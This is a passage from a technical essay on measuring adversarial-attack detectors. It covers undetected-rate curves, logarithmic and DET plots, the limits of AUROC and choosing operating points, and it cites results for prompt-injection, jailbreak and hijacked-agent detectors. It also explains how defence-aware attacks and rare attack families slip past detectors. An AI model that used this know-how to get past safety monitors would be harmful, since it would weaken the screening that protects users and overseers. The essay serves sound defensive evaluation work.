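The system in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* is of this kind. It extends the redrawing detector of Qin and colleagues to three tests:

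- The global threshold test is the original detector's rule, with an adjustable threshold θ on the distance between the image and the redrawing.
- The local best test redraws the image from every class's capsule in turn. It flags the image if some other class gives a closer redrawing than the chosen class does.
- The cycle-consistency test feeds the redrawing back into the classifier and flags the image if the classifier gives the redrawing a different label.

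The system flags an image if any of its three tests does, so an attack must get past all of them. Only the global threshold test has an adjustable threshold, θ. At θ = 0, this test flags every image that the network does not redraw perfectly, which gives the right-hand end of the curve. As θ grows, it flags fewer images, until only the two fixed tests flag any. The share of ordinary images that those two tests flag is the minimum false positive rate, so the curve has no points to the left of it.

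The undetected rate at that leftmost point is usually below the attack success rate, because the fixed tests also catch attacks. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* reports that around 22% of white-box PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 went undetected "with the smallest False Positive Rate". Since 49.3% of the attempts fooled the classifier, the system detected a little over half of the successful ones at that point. A defender also needs to know what the smallest false positive rate is, because an undetected rate of 22% would be good at a false positive rate of 1% and poor at 20%.

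The floor depends on the network as well as on the rule. The researchers trained their network to give each redrawing the same label as the original image, which is what the cycle-consistency test checks. On a network with the same architecture but without that training, the test flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, so any system that included the test would have flagged at least a third of them at every setting of θ. For the network with the extra training, the paper reports results for all three tests at a false positive rate of 5%, so the two fixed tests together can't have flagged more than 5% of clean images.

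The researchers left out the cycle-consistency test when they plotted a curve for the network without the extra training step. That was sensible, but it makes the comparison between the two networks harder to interpret. The network with the better curve had both the extra training and the extra test, so the plot doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers used a defence-aware attack to produce the curves.

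Adding a fixed test does not always improve a curve. At a given θ, the test cannot raise the undetected rate, but it can raise the false positive rate, and a detector without the test might do just as well at that higher rate by lowering its threshold. In the ten-score example, suppose a fixed rule also flags two ordinary inputs (one that scored 3 and the one that scored 5) and three successful attacks (the one that scored 4, one of those that scored 5 and one of those that scored 7). The false positive rate can now go no lower than 20%. At that rate, the combined detector with its threshold at 8 has an undetected rate of 30%, compared with 40% for the score alone. With the threshold at 6, the combined detector has a false positive rate of 30% and an undetected rate of 20%, the same as the score alone with its threshold at 4. A defender with a false-positive budget of 10% cannot use the combined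 detector. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* found that the three tests together always beat any one of them on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, but combining tests does not guarantee that result.

A designer can often remove the floor by turning the rule back into a score. The cycle-consistency test could use the probability that the classifier assigns to the original label for the redrawing, and flag the image if that probability falls below an adjustable threshold. The detector would then have two thresholds, and its operating points would fill a region of the plot. The useful curve is the lower left edge of that region, which shows the lowest undetected rate achievable with any pair of thresholds at each false positive rate.

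A system that flags an input only when all of its tests agree has the opposite limitation. For example, the detector in *BASIS* rejects a text only if it predicts both that an injection is present and that it will work. If a designer fixed the threshold for the first prediction and swept only the threshold for the second, the curve could reach a false positive rate of zero. But it might never reach an undetected rate of zero, because any successful attack that the first prediction missed would get through at every setting.

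### Linear and logarithmic axes

A plot with a linear axis from 0% to 100% shows the whole trade-off, including both endpoints and the reference line for random flagging. But if the plot is ten centimetres wide, all false positive rates below 1% fall within one millimetre, so it is nearly useless for a defender who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand.

Many defenders are in that position, because ordinary inputs far outnumber attacks. For this reason, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which studies detectors of prompts that try to make a language model ignore its safety rules, measures true positive rates at false positive rates as low as 0.1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses a false positive rate of 1% for detectors that screen everything an AI agent reads from its tools. *PromptShield* (2025) measured a false positive rate of 2.9% and a true positive rate of 22.8% for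 PromptGuard, a popular prompt-injection detector, at its default threshold, and judged 2.9% too high for practical use. On a linear plot, that operating point is almost at the left edge.

A logarithmic axis gives the same width to each factor of ten, so on an axis from 0.01% to 100%, the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, plotted the same ROC curve on linear and logarithmic axes to show the difference. The curve was for a privacy attack that guesses whether a model was trained on a particular example, so a false positive is an example wrongly guessed to be training data. One simple version of the attack guessed correctly 60% of the time, against 50% for chance, but it did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% its true positive rate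 was zero. The range below 20% takes up most of the width of the logarithmic plot, which makes the failure easy to see. Carlini and colleagues recommend always publishing the full curve on logarithmic axes, even when a paper also reports a single figure at a low false positive rate.

Their advice also suits detectors, with two reservations. First, a logarithmic axis can't show zero, so a point with no false positives disappears from the plot. In the ten-score example, this would remove the operating point at threshold 8, which some defenders would choose. Second, the left side of the plot depends on very few inputs. One of the test sets in *Passing the Test You Trained On* has 339 ordinary tool outputs, so the smallest possible nonzero false positive rate is about 0.3%, and sampling error makes points near that rate unreliable.

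The scale of the vertical axis matters too. A linear scale separates undetected rates of 60% and 40%, but it makes 1% and 0.1% look the same, although a detector at 1% misses ten times as many attacks as one at 0.1%.

### The detection error tradeoff plot

Speech recognition researchers had the problem of crowded curves long before, when they were testing systems that decide whether a recording is of a particular speaker. The ROC curves of the good systems bunched together in the top left corner. *The DET curve in assessment of detection task performance* (Martin, Doddington and colleagues, 1997) introduced the detection error tradeoff (DET) plot to spread the curves out. It has the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical axis. Both are error rates, so the best systems are at the lower left, as on an undetected-rate plot.

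Both axes use a normal deviate scale. It plots each rate at the point, measured in standard deviations from the mean, where a bell curve has that fraction of its area to the left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes −1, 2.3% becomes −2 and 0.13% becomes −3, so these four rates are equally spaced. The scale stretches small rates, much as a logarithmic scale does, but it also stretches rates near 100% in the same way.

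The scale has another convenient property. Suppose the scores of ordinary inputs follow a bell curve with mean u₀, and those of attacks follow one with mean u₁ and the same standard deviation σ. With the threshold at c, the two rates on the normal deviate scale are

x = (u₀ − c) / σ for false alarms

y = (c − u₁) / σ for misses

Adding them removes c, which leaves

x + y = −(u₁ − u₀) / σ

This is a straight line that slopes down at 45 degrees. Its distance from the origin depends only on how far apart the two groups are. If the means are three standard deviations apart, a false alarm rate of 2.3% goes with a miss rate of 16%, and a false alarm rate of 0.13% goes with a miss rate of 50%. If the means are equal, the line passes through the centre of the plot, which represents chance performance. If the groups have different standard deviations, the line is still straight but has a different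 slope. Martin and colleagues therefore treat a straight DET curve as confirmation that the scores are normally distributed. scikit-learn's documentation recommends the plot for much the same reasons as its inventors did, since curves that nearly coincide over much of a ROC plot are separated along most of their length on a DET plot.

This test of the scores works on an undetected-rate curve only if every attack succeeds. If 80% of attacks succeed, the undetected rate levels off at 80% on the left of the plot, however high the threshold, so the line bends even if the scores follow normal distributions exactly. Someone who wants straight lines can instead plot the pass rate of successful attacks, which approaches 100%, and state the attack success rate beside the plot.

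The speech researchers also marked operating points on their curves, which can be done on any of these axes. One was the threshold each system actually used. Another was the threshold that minimized a weighted average of the two error rates. In one evaluation, a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm. If the two points were far apart, the system's builders had chosen their threshold badly for those weights. In the ten-score example, with the undetected rate in place of the miss rate, equal weights give a tie between thresholds 6 and 4. Weighting the undetected rate ten times as heavily as the false-positive rate makes 1 the best threshold, where the detector flags 90% of ordinary inputs.

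## Comparing detectors, and what single numbers leave out

Suppose researchers plot undetected-rate versus false-positive-rate curves for two detectors guarding the same model, using the same attacks and the same ordinary inputs. Sometimes the plot shows that one detector is better, but often the better choice depends on how many false alarms the defender can tolerate. Ranking the detectors by a single number requires an assumption about that tolerance, which papers rarely state.

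### Dominance and crossing curves

One curve dominates another if its undetected rate is no higher at any false positive rate and is lower at one or more. A defender choosing between the two detectors should then use the one with the dominating curve, regardless of how rare attacks are or how harmful false alarms are, because it misses no more attacks than the other at any given false positive rate.

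Dominance holds only for the inputs tested. A different attack, or a different collection of ordinary inputs, could make the curves cross.

When two detectors' curves cross, each detector has a lower undetected rate than the other at some false positive rates. Neither is better at every operating point, so the claim that "A is better than B" is incomplete without a false positive rate.

If every attack succeeds, the detector with the dominant curve also has the higher AUROC, because a lower curve has less area beneath it. But a detector with an equal or higher AUROC can still be much worse at the operating point a defender needs.

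### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Consider two invented detectors, A and B, and suppose that every attack fools the model. With f for the false positive rate, their curves are:

undetected rate of A = 0.5 × (1 − f)

undetected rate of B = max(0, 1 − 2f)

A's curve would arise if half of the attacks scored higher than any ordinary input and the other half scored just like ordinary inputs. B's would arise if every attack scored like an input from the more suspicious half of ordinary inputs.

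The region under A's curve is a triangle with height 0.5 and base 1, and the region under B's is a triangle with height 1 and base 0.5. Both have an area of 0.25. Since every attack succeeds, AUROC is one minus this area, so both detectors have an AUROC of 0.75.

| False positive rate | Undetected rate of A | Undetected rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 1% | 49.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 45% | 80% |
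| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 0% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, B misses nearly twice as many attacks as A and is close to useless. The curves cross at a false positive rate of one third. At 50%, B misses no attacks, while A still misses a quarter of them. Few defenders could accept a false positive rate of 50%, but someone who has staff to check half of all inputs by hand and can't tolerate a single successful attack should choose B.

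A defender who has both detectors can do better than with either one alone. Suppose the defender sends a random third of inputs to A, with the threshold just high enough to flag no ordinary input, and the rest to B at a false positive rate of 50%. Overall, a third of ordinary inputs raise an alarm and a sixth of attacks get through. At the same false positive rate, either detector alone would let through a third of attacks. However, an attacker who can resubmit a rejected input gets another chance to be sent to A.

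### What each number fixes

Here are seven summaries of the same two curves. Malinin and Gales used the equal-error rate, which is the value at which the undetected rate equals the false positive rate.

| Measure | A | B | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy, with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary inputs | 75% | 75% | Tie |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| Equal-error rate | 33.3% | 33.3% | Tie |
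| Undetected rate at 5% FPR | 47.5% | 90% | A |
| Average undetected rate from 0% to 10% FPR | 47.5% | 90% | A |
| FPR at 90% TPR | 80% | 45% | B |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 90% | 47.5% | B |

A paper could support any of the three verdicts without a false statement.

**Accuracy** fixes one threshold and the share of attacks in the test set. A reaches its 75% by flagging no ordinary inputs and half of the attacks, and B reaches the same figure by flagging every attack and half of the ordinary inputs. The ranking also changes with the test set. If three quarters of the inputs were ordinary, A's highest accuracy would be 87.5%, while B could do no better than the 75% it would get by flagging nothing. If three quarters were attacks, the two figures would swap. (The accuracy of a whole system that may reject inputs is a different measure, with its own problems.)

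**AUROC** averages a detector's performance over all thresholds. It normally counts failed attacks as well as successful ones. In the previous section's ten-score example, raising the scores of the two failed attacks to 10 increases the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.81, although the detector catches no more successful attacks.

**The undetected rate at a fixed false positive rate** measures the share of attacks a detector misses when false alarms are held to a defender's limit. It also allows a fair comparison between detectors with very different default settings. At their default thresholds, the fifteen prompt-injection detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* flagged anything from none to over 90% of harmless tool outputs, so comparing their detection rates at those thresholds would have meant little. The number leaves out the rest of the curve, so it doesn't show whether a slightly higher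 false positive rate would stop many more attacks, or whether a much lower one would stop almost as many. Researchers should also choose the false positive rate before they see the results, since whether A or B looks better depends on whether they choose 5% or 50%.

**The false positive rate at 90% or 95% TPR** fixes the share of attacks caught and measures the false alarms that result. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) uses the 95% version. The measure suits a defender who must catch nearly everything. For A and B it gives rates of 45% or more, so most defenders learn only that 90% detection would cause too many false alarms. They don't learn what share of attacks they could catch at a false positive rate they can tolerate. The measure also fixes the miss rate but not the undetected rate. If some attacks fail, a true positive rate of 90% is compatible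 with any undetected rate from zero to 10%.

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) avoids the second problem by testing only on attacks that fooled the classifier. Its detectors identify altered texts by measuring how far a network's internal representation of a text lies from those of its training examples. The results below cover two distance measures and two layers of BERT, a language model used in the paper as a text classifier.

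| Distance measure and layer | AUROC | FPR at 90% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 88.8% | 49.7% |
| Mahalanobis, output layer | 90.1% | 32.3% |
| Halfspace-mass, last hidden layer | 92.0% | 32.1% |
| Halfspace-mass, output layer | 91.9% | 35.8% |

The first two detectors differ by 1.3 points of AUROC and by more than 17 points of false positive rate. Of the two output-layer detectors, halfspace-mass has the better AUROC and Mahalanobis has the better false positive rate. These are averages over 270 tests, so they don't show that the curves crossed in any particular test, but halfspace-mass can't have dominated in all of them.

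**The area over a limited range** leaves out the false positive rates that nobody would accept. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives an average undetected rate, such as the 47.5% and 90% in the table for false positive rates from 0% to 10%. This is a sensible compromise if the defender knows only roughly how many false alarms are tolerable. It can still hide a point in the range where the curves cross. From 0% to 50%, the averages are 37.5% for A and 50% for B, so A looks better, even though B is better at every false positive rate above one third. Papers that use this measure need to state the range, because figures for different ranges aren't comparable.

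### The case for AUROC and the reply

AUROC became a common measure of detector performance for good reasons. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed three detectors but did not report their accuracy, because accuracy depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how a practitioner weighs missed attacks against false alarms. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It can also be read as a probability, which makes it easy to explain.

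The best defence of AUROC is still that researchers who publish a detector don't know who will use it. A result at a false positive rate of 5% is of little use to a reader who can accept only 0.1%, and choosing 5% may favour one detector over another for no good reason. AUROC also varies less across tests. In the BERT results of Colombo and colleagues, its standard deviation was 5 to 9 points, compared with 19 to 25 points for the false positive rate at 90% TPR.

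A deployed detector runs at one threshold, but AUROC averages over all of them. If every attack succeeds, one minus AUROC is the equally weighted average of the undetected rate over false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Half of the weight goes to false positive rates above 50%. Only a hundredth goes to those below 1%, so two detectors whose curves agree from 1% upward can't differ by more than 0.01 in AUROC, even though one might stop nearly every attack at a false positive rate of 0.1% and the other might stop none. AUROC still involves a choice about thresholds, which is to give equal weight to a range of false positive rates that is mostly irrelevant. Its steadiness comes partly from the same averaging.

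The probability reading doesn't justify using the area under the curve either. A detector in use has to flag or pass each input on its own, and never has to pick out the attack from a pair of one attack and one ordinary input.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when attacks are much rarer than ordinary inputs, and they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct against the true positive rate. But that area depends on the share of attacks in the test set, so it has some of the same weakness as accuracy. They also offered a rough scale for AUROC, which they called debatable, with 90% to 100% as "excellent" and 70% to 80% as "fair". A and B would both be rated fair, although B performs worse than that rating suggests at any false positive rate below 10%.

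In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a ROC curve from any defence that refuses to classify some inputs. The request comes under the heading of accuracy on clean inputs, and the curve is meant to show how that accuracy falls as the rejection threshold changes. This supports publishing the curve rather than AUROC alone, because the area doesn't show the effect of changing the threshold.

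AUROC can still help a designer check whether a score contains any useful information, and *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) would keep it as a secondary measure. The full curve is better for choosing a detector. If there is room for only a few numbers, undetected rates at two or three false positive rates chosen in advance would be more useful than AUROC.

### Jailbreak detectors for vision-language models

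The difference can be large with real detectors. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, reported both AUROC and the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for the same detectors. Vision-language models take images as well as text, and a jailbreak is an input designed to make such a model answer a request it would normally refuse.

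The researchers tested their own detector, LoD, and five earlier ones on three models, with five kinds of attack. LoD estimates, at each layer of the model, the probability that the model regards the input as unsafe. A second network, trained only on safe inputs, reconstructs these probabilities, and a large error means the input is suspicious. GradSafe and HiddenDetect also use information from inside the model, while JailGuard, MirrorCheck and CIDER use only its inputs and outputs.

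These are the averages over the five attacks on one of the models, LLaVA.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| LoD | 0.9999 | 99.9% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.8665 | 49.1% |
| GradSafe | 0.7303 | 56.8% |
| JailGuard | 0.7292 | 11.0% |
| MirrorCheck | 0.5515 | 1.8% |
| CIDER | 0.4508 | 2.4% |

GradSafe and JailGuard are a real pair like A and B. Their average AUROCs were almost identical, but at a false positive rate of 1%, GradSafe caught about five times as many attacks as JailGuard. HiddenDetect had a much higher AUROC than GradSafe but caught fewer attacks at the same false positive rate.

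Under VAJM, an attack that makes small gradient-based changes to the image, MirrorCheck had an AUROC of 0.93 and GradSafe 0.77. But at a 1% false-positive rate, MirrorCheck caught 8% of the attacks and GradSafe caught 38%. The two detectors' curves must have crossed, because MirrorCheck could only have the higher AUROC if it caught more attacks than GradSafe at other false-positive rates.

Across all three models, the five earlier detectors caught fewer than 10% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate in 43 of the 75 combinations of detector, attack and model. Some of these detectors also had poor AUROCs, so their failure at 1% is unsurprising, but others had good ones. On the model CogVLM, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.91 against the MML attack, which would be "excellent" on the 2016 scale, but it caught none of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

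The test used only 400 safe inputs, so a 1% false positive rate corresponds to four of them and the rates are imprecise. The true positive rates are also calculated over attacked inputs, so they don't show how many of the missed attacks would have worked. Neither limitation is likely to explain a gap as large as 11% to 57%.

LoD comes closest in the study to dominating the other detectors. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 in every combination, which leaves almost no room for another curve to be better anywhere. But when Liang and colleagues kept the same attacks and took the safe inputs from a different collection, GradSafe had the higher AUROC under MML on LLaVA, 0.996 against 0.971, so LoD can't have dominated GradSafe on those inputs.

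### Choosing an operating point

A defender who knows roughly how common attacks are, and what each kind of mistake costs, can choose a point on the curve by calculation. Let a be the share of inputs that are attempted attacks, C the cost of an undetected successful attack, and c the cost of a false positive. At a false positive rate f with undetected rate U, the average cost per input is:

cost = a × C × U + (1 − a) × c × f

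Lowering the threshold slightly raises f and reduces U. It is worth doing as long as the saving from fewer undetected attacks exceeds the cost of the extra false alarms. On a smooth curve, the lowest cost is where the two balance:

−(slope of the curve) = ((1 − a) / a) × (c / C)

The right-hand side, R, is the number of percentage points by which the undetected rate must fall to justify one more percentage point of false positives. R is larger when attacks are rarer or less harmful, or when false alarms are more harmful. The larger R is, the further left the best point lies, where the curve is steeper.

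Take the previous section's ten-score example and suppose that one input in ten is an attack and that an undetected attack does five times as much harm as a false alarm. Then R = 9 × 1/5 = 1.8. Raising the false positive rate from 0% to 10% reduces the undetected rate from 60% to 40%, or two points for each point of false positives, which is more than R. Raising it again to 30% reduces the undetected rate to 20%, or one point for each point of false positives, which is less than R, so 10% is the best false positive rate. If an undetected attack did 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, R would be 0.45 and the best false positive rate would be 50%.

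Measured curves have steps, and a flat stretch may come before another steep drop, so computing the cost at every threshold and taking the lowest is safer than stopping where the slope first falls below R. The defender can then compare two detectors by their lowest costs, even if their curves cross.

Suppose A screens a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags about 50 attacks and 9,999 ordinary inputs, so only about one flag in 200 is correct. B would also flag 9,999 ordinary inputs, but only two attacks.

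The slope condition shows that a false-positive rate of 1% is a bad choice for A anyway. With a threshold just above the highest ordinary score, A flags 50 attacks and no ordinary inputs. Lowering the threshold until the false-positive rate reaches 1% adds 9,999 false alarms and catches only half an attack more on average. Comparing the detectors at a fixed 1% would correctly rank A above B but give a poor threshold for A.

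At a false positive rate of 50%, B stops all 100 attacks and raises 499,950 false alarms. Compared with A at a false positive rate of zero, B stops 50 more attacks, with 9,999 false alarms for each. The defender should therefore choose B only if an undetected attack is more than 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. R equals one at this threshold, which does not depend on the false positive rate of one third at which the curves cross.

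Rare attacks have the same effect on measured detectors. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that examine records of what AI agents did with their tools, looking for agents that hidden instructions had redirected. They calculated precision, the share of flags that are correct, from the two rates and the share of attacks:

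precision = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR)

One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, and with attacks making up 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each correct one. With equal numbers of attacks and ordinary sessions, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 80%. Published tests tend to be closer to this equal mix. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share.

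The calculation's weak point is its inputs. Few defenders know how often they will be attacked, and attackers may come more often once they find a method that works. Only the combination R matters, so a tenfold error in the frequency of rare attacks has nearly the same effect as a tenfold error in the cost ratio. A defender can try a range of values for R, and if the same detector has the lowest cost over the whole plausible range, a precise estimate isn't needed. The 2019 guide describes one extreme of the range, where attacks are very unlikely and errors on them are not very costly, so any loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable.

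### How pooling hides an attack family

A test set often contains several families of attacks, each produced by a different method. If researchers pool them into one curve, the undetected rate is an average weighted by how many attacks of each family they happened to include.

Suppose a test set has 900 attacks from family X and 100 from family Y, all of which fool the model. At a false positive rate of 1%, detector C misses 2% of X and every attack in Y. That is 18 + 100 = 118 missed attacks, so its pooled undetected rate is 11.8%. Detector D misses 15% of each family, so its pooled rate is 15%. C has the lower pooled rate, but an attacker who discovers family Y will use only that family, and then every attack gets past C, compared with 15% for D. If the test set had contained 500 attacks from each family, C's pooled rate would have been 51% and D's still 15%.

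If the attacks in Y score lower than nearly all ordinary inputs, C's pooled curve falls quickly to about 10% and then stays flat almost to the right-hand edge. A long flat stretch above zero, which a single point wouldn't show, is a reason to check which attacks are going undetected. Difficult attacks scattered across every family could produce the same shape, so the pooled curve alone isn't enough to tell whether the missed attacks are concentrated in one family.

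On LLaVA, at a 1% false positive rate, GradSafe caught every MML attack but no attacks from UMK, which alters the image and also adds a hostile text prefix. You can't tell from its average over five attacks, 56.8%, that one of them always passes. A lower threshold wouldn't help much, because GradSafe's AUROC under UMK was 0.056, which means it nearly always rated the attacked inputs as less suspicious than the safe ones.

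The source of the attacks can matter as much as the method. PIGuard, a detector tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark, BIPIA, and 2.1% of those in another, AgentDojo, with the false positive rate set to 1% on each. The rankings of the tested detectors on the two benchmarks were practically unrelated.

The same attack with a different setting can count as a different family. The Carlini-Wagner attack can produce images that barely cross into the wrong category or images that the network misclassifies with high confidence. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that several leading detectors, and the simpler version of their own, did poorly when the attacks had a mixture of confidence levels. They suggested that the signs of tampering these detectors look for may appear only in images close to the boundary between categories.

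The simplest remedy is to plot one curve for each family, using the same ordinary inputs, so that a given false positive rate corresponds to the same threshold on every curve. A defender who expects attackers to find the best method can then judge the detector by the highest curve at the chosen false positive rate.

Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, use a stricter rule, attacking each image in several ways and counting a detection only if the detector recognises all of the attacks. They argue that tests with a single assumed attack make detectors look too good and can bias comparisons between them. Under their rule, a detector's miss rate can be higher than its miss rate on the worst attack family. If a detector misses 10% of images under one attack and a different 10% under another, an attacker who can try both gets past it on 20% of images.

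To apply this idea to the undetected rate, researchers would count an image as lost if at least one attack on it both fools the model and goes unflagged. At a fixed threshold, adding an attack can raise this rate but never lower it, so two papers' figures are comparable only if they used the same list of attacks.

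## Attacks designed with the detector in mind

An undetected-rate curve measures one detector against one attack. When Qin and colleagues ran a standard targeted PGD attack on CapsNet, their capsule network, the undetected rate on MNIST digits was 0%. They then ran a defence-aware attack, designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. With the same network, threshold and perturbation bound, the undetected rate rose to 33.7%.

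The false positive rate was 5% both times because it depends only on ordinary inputs. A new attack can therefore move points on the curve up or down, but not sideways. A real attacker will use any attack that works, so the defender needs to know how high the curve could go.

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because it is unreasonable to expect the method to stay secret. They consider it a bare minimum to test against an attacker who is unaware of the detector. A high curve in such a test is enough to reject a detector, but a low curve is little evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who has read the paper describing it.

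### The worst-case curve

Suppose an attacker may alter an image x in any way within the perturbation bound. Let m(x) be the lowest detector score among the altered images that fool the classifier. If none do, the image is safe at every threshold, and m(x) is infinite.

An attacker can beat the system on x at threshold θ if some alteration that fools the classifier scores θ or less, which is the same as saying that m(x) ≤ θ. Therefore

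worst-case undetected rate at θ = (images with m(x) ≤ θ) / (all images)

The worst-case curve plots this rate against the false positive rate at each threshold. It shows the highest undetected rate any allowed attack could reach at each false positive rate. For targeted attacks, the definition of m(x) includes only alterations that produce the target label.

Finding m(x) exactly would mean checking every allowed alteration, and Carlini and colleagues note that worst-case quantities of this kind are usually intractable to compute. A real attack tries some alterations and keeps the best one it finds, so its lowest successful score is never below m(x). The worst case therefore includes every image on which the attack evades the detector, and perhaps others that the attack missed. A measured curve is thus a lower bound on the worst-case curve for the same images, at every false positive rate.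 A low curve can come from a good detector or a poor attack, and the plot alone doesn't show which.

Published results sometimes show that an attack fell short of the worst case. On MNIST, the defence-aware attacks of Qin and colleagues on CNN+R, their plain convolutional network, had an undetected rate of 71.2% when targeted and 70.5% when untargeted. Any successful targeted attack also meets the untargeted goal, since it produces a wrong label. If both attacks used the same images, the untargeted worst case must therefore be at least 71.2%, and the untargeted attack failed on some images where it could have succeeded.

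Another way to check whether an attack is strong enough is to raise the perturbation bound. An attacker who may change pixels by up to 8/255 can still choose to change them by only 1/255, so raising the bound can't lower the worst-case curve. If a measured undetected rate falls when the bound rises, the attack at the larger bound is probably too weak.

### Different attacks at different thresholds

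One attack may fool the classifier often but leave obvious signs, while another fools it less often but looks more ordinary. Which attack is stronger depends on the detector's threshold. The invented scores below are for five images under two attacks.

| Image | Score under attack X | Score under attack Y | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | attack fails | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
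| 4 | 5 | attack fails | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the ordinary inputs are the ten from the earlier worked example, so that thresholds of 6, 4 and 3 give false positive rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. The undetected rates are then:

| False positive rate | X alone | Y alone | Better attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

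X is the stronger attack at a false positive rate of 10%, and Y is stronger at 30% and 50%. A researcher who ran only X would report an undetected rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 30%. The two attacks together reach 80% under the previous section's rule, which counts an image as lost if either attack succeeds on it. Taking the higher of the two curves at that false positive rate would give only 60%. Carlini and colleagues also recommend reporting the best attack for each example, and add that no attack is strongest against every model.

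The last column takes little extra work. For each image, researchers keep the lowest detector score among all successful attacks, then sweep the threshold over those scores. The resulting curve is still a lower bound on the worst case, but it is at least as close to it as any of the separate curves.

A single defence-aware attack can have the same problem. It has to balance fooling the classifier against looking ordinary to the detector, and the best balance depends on how strict the detector is. If researchers tune the attack at a false positive rate of 5% and then sweep the threshold over the same images, the measured undetected rate may be close to the worst case near 5% but well below it at 0.1%. They can retune the attack at several thresholds and pool the results, since an altered image that passes a strict threshold also passes every looser one.

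### Proofs as upper bounds

Better attacks can only raise the lower bound. An upper bound requires a proof that no allowed alteration succeeds. Some classifiers can provide a certificate, which guarantees that no change within a certain distance of an input would alter its label. Tramèr points out that such a classifier can also act as a detector by flagging every input it can't certify. If the classifier labels an original image correctly but mislabels an altered version within that distance, it can't certify the altered version, so the detector flags it.

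But the detector also flags ordinary inputs that lack a certificate, so its false positive rate may be high. According to Carlini and colleagues, these proofs also cover only the images tested, and often require a network designed for the purpose. When they wrote in 2019, the best defences without proofs appeared far more robust than those with them. For most published detectors, then, the only evidence about the worst-case undetected rate is a lower bound from the attacks tried so far.

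### The 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) shows how far a measured curve can be from the worst case. The paper proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how the network's outputs change. Ordinary images tend to keep their label, while the outputs for attacked images tend to move back towards the correct one. The paper reported that the detector caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate below 1%.

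Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, built a second version, in which a small neural network uses the same outputs to flag images, and then attacked both versions. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* compares their results with those of its own three-rule detector. The undetected rates are for a false positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Standard Carlini-Wagner attack | Defence-aware attack |
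|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 0.1% | 97.8% |
| Classifier-based version | 0.0% | 98.4% |
| Three-rule detector | 4.6% | 28.9% |

The ranking reverses when the attacker takes the detector into account. The classifier-based version did best in the standard results but let through nearly all of these attacks.

The figures for the first two detectors are one minus the true positive rates that Hosseini and colleagues published, so they aren't quite comparable with the others. This makes little difference here, because more than 99% of the attacks fooled the classifier. The true undetected rate for the statistical test under the defence-aware attack must therefore be between about 96.8% and 97.8%.

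A bigger problem is that "Carlini-Wagner" refers to two different attacks, run on different networks. The one that Hosseini and colleagues used limits the change to each pixel, while the one in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* limits the overall size of the change. Standard PGD was also stronger than Carlini-Wagner against the three-rule detector, leaving around 22% undetected at the detector's smallest false positive rate. Part of the rise from 4.6% to 28.9% would therefore have happened even if the attacker had ignored the detector, because the kind of attack was different.

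Qin and colleagues' results show a cleaner reversal. The undetected rates are for untargeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST, with the same networks, thresholds and perturbation bound in both columns.

| Network | Standard PGD | Defence-aware PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 51% | 75.5% |
| CNN+CR | 24% | 86.0% |
| CNN+R | 34% | 90.0% |

CapsNet had the worst result under the standard attack and the best under the defence-aware one. A ranking based on standard attacks can therefore mislead even in a well-controlled comparison.

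### How much the defence-aware figures prove

The undetected rates of 97.8% and 28.9% are both lower bounds, since a better attack could raise them. The 97.8% is already high enough to show that the statistical test fails. The 28.9% is only what one attack achieved against the newer detector, and a different attack might reach 40% or 90%. The comparison is therefore much better evidence against the two older detectors than in favour of the newer one.

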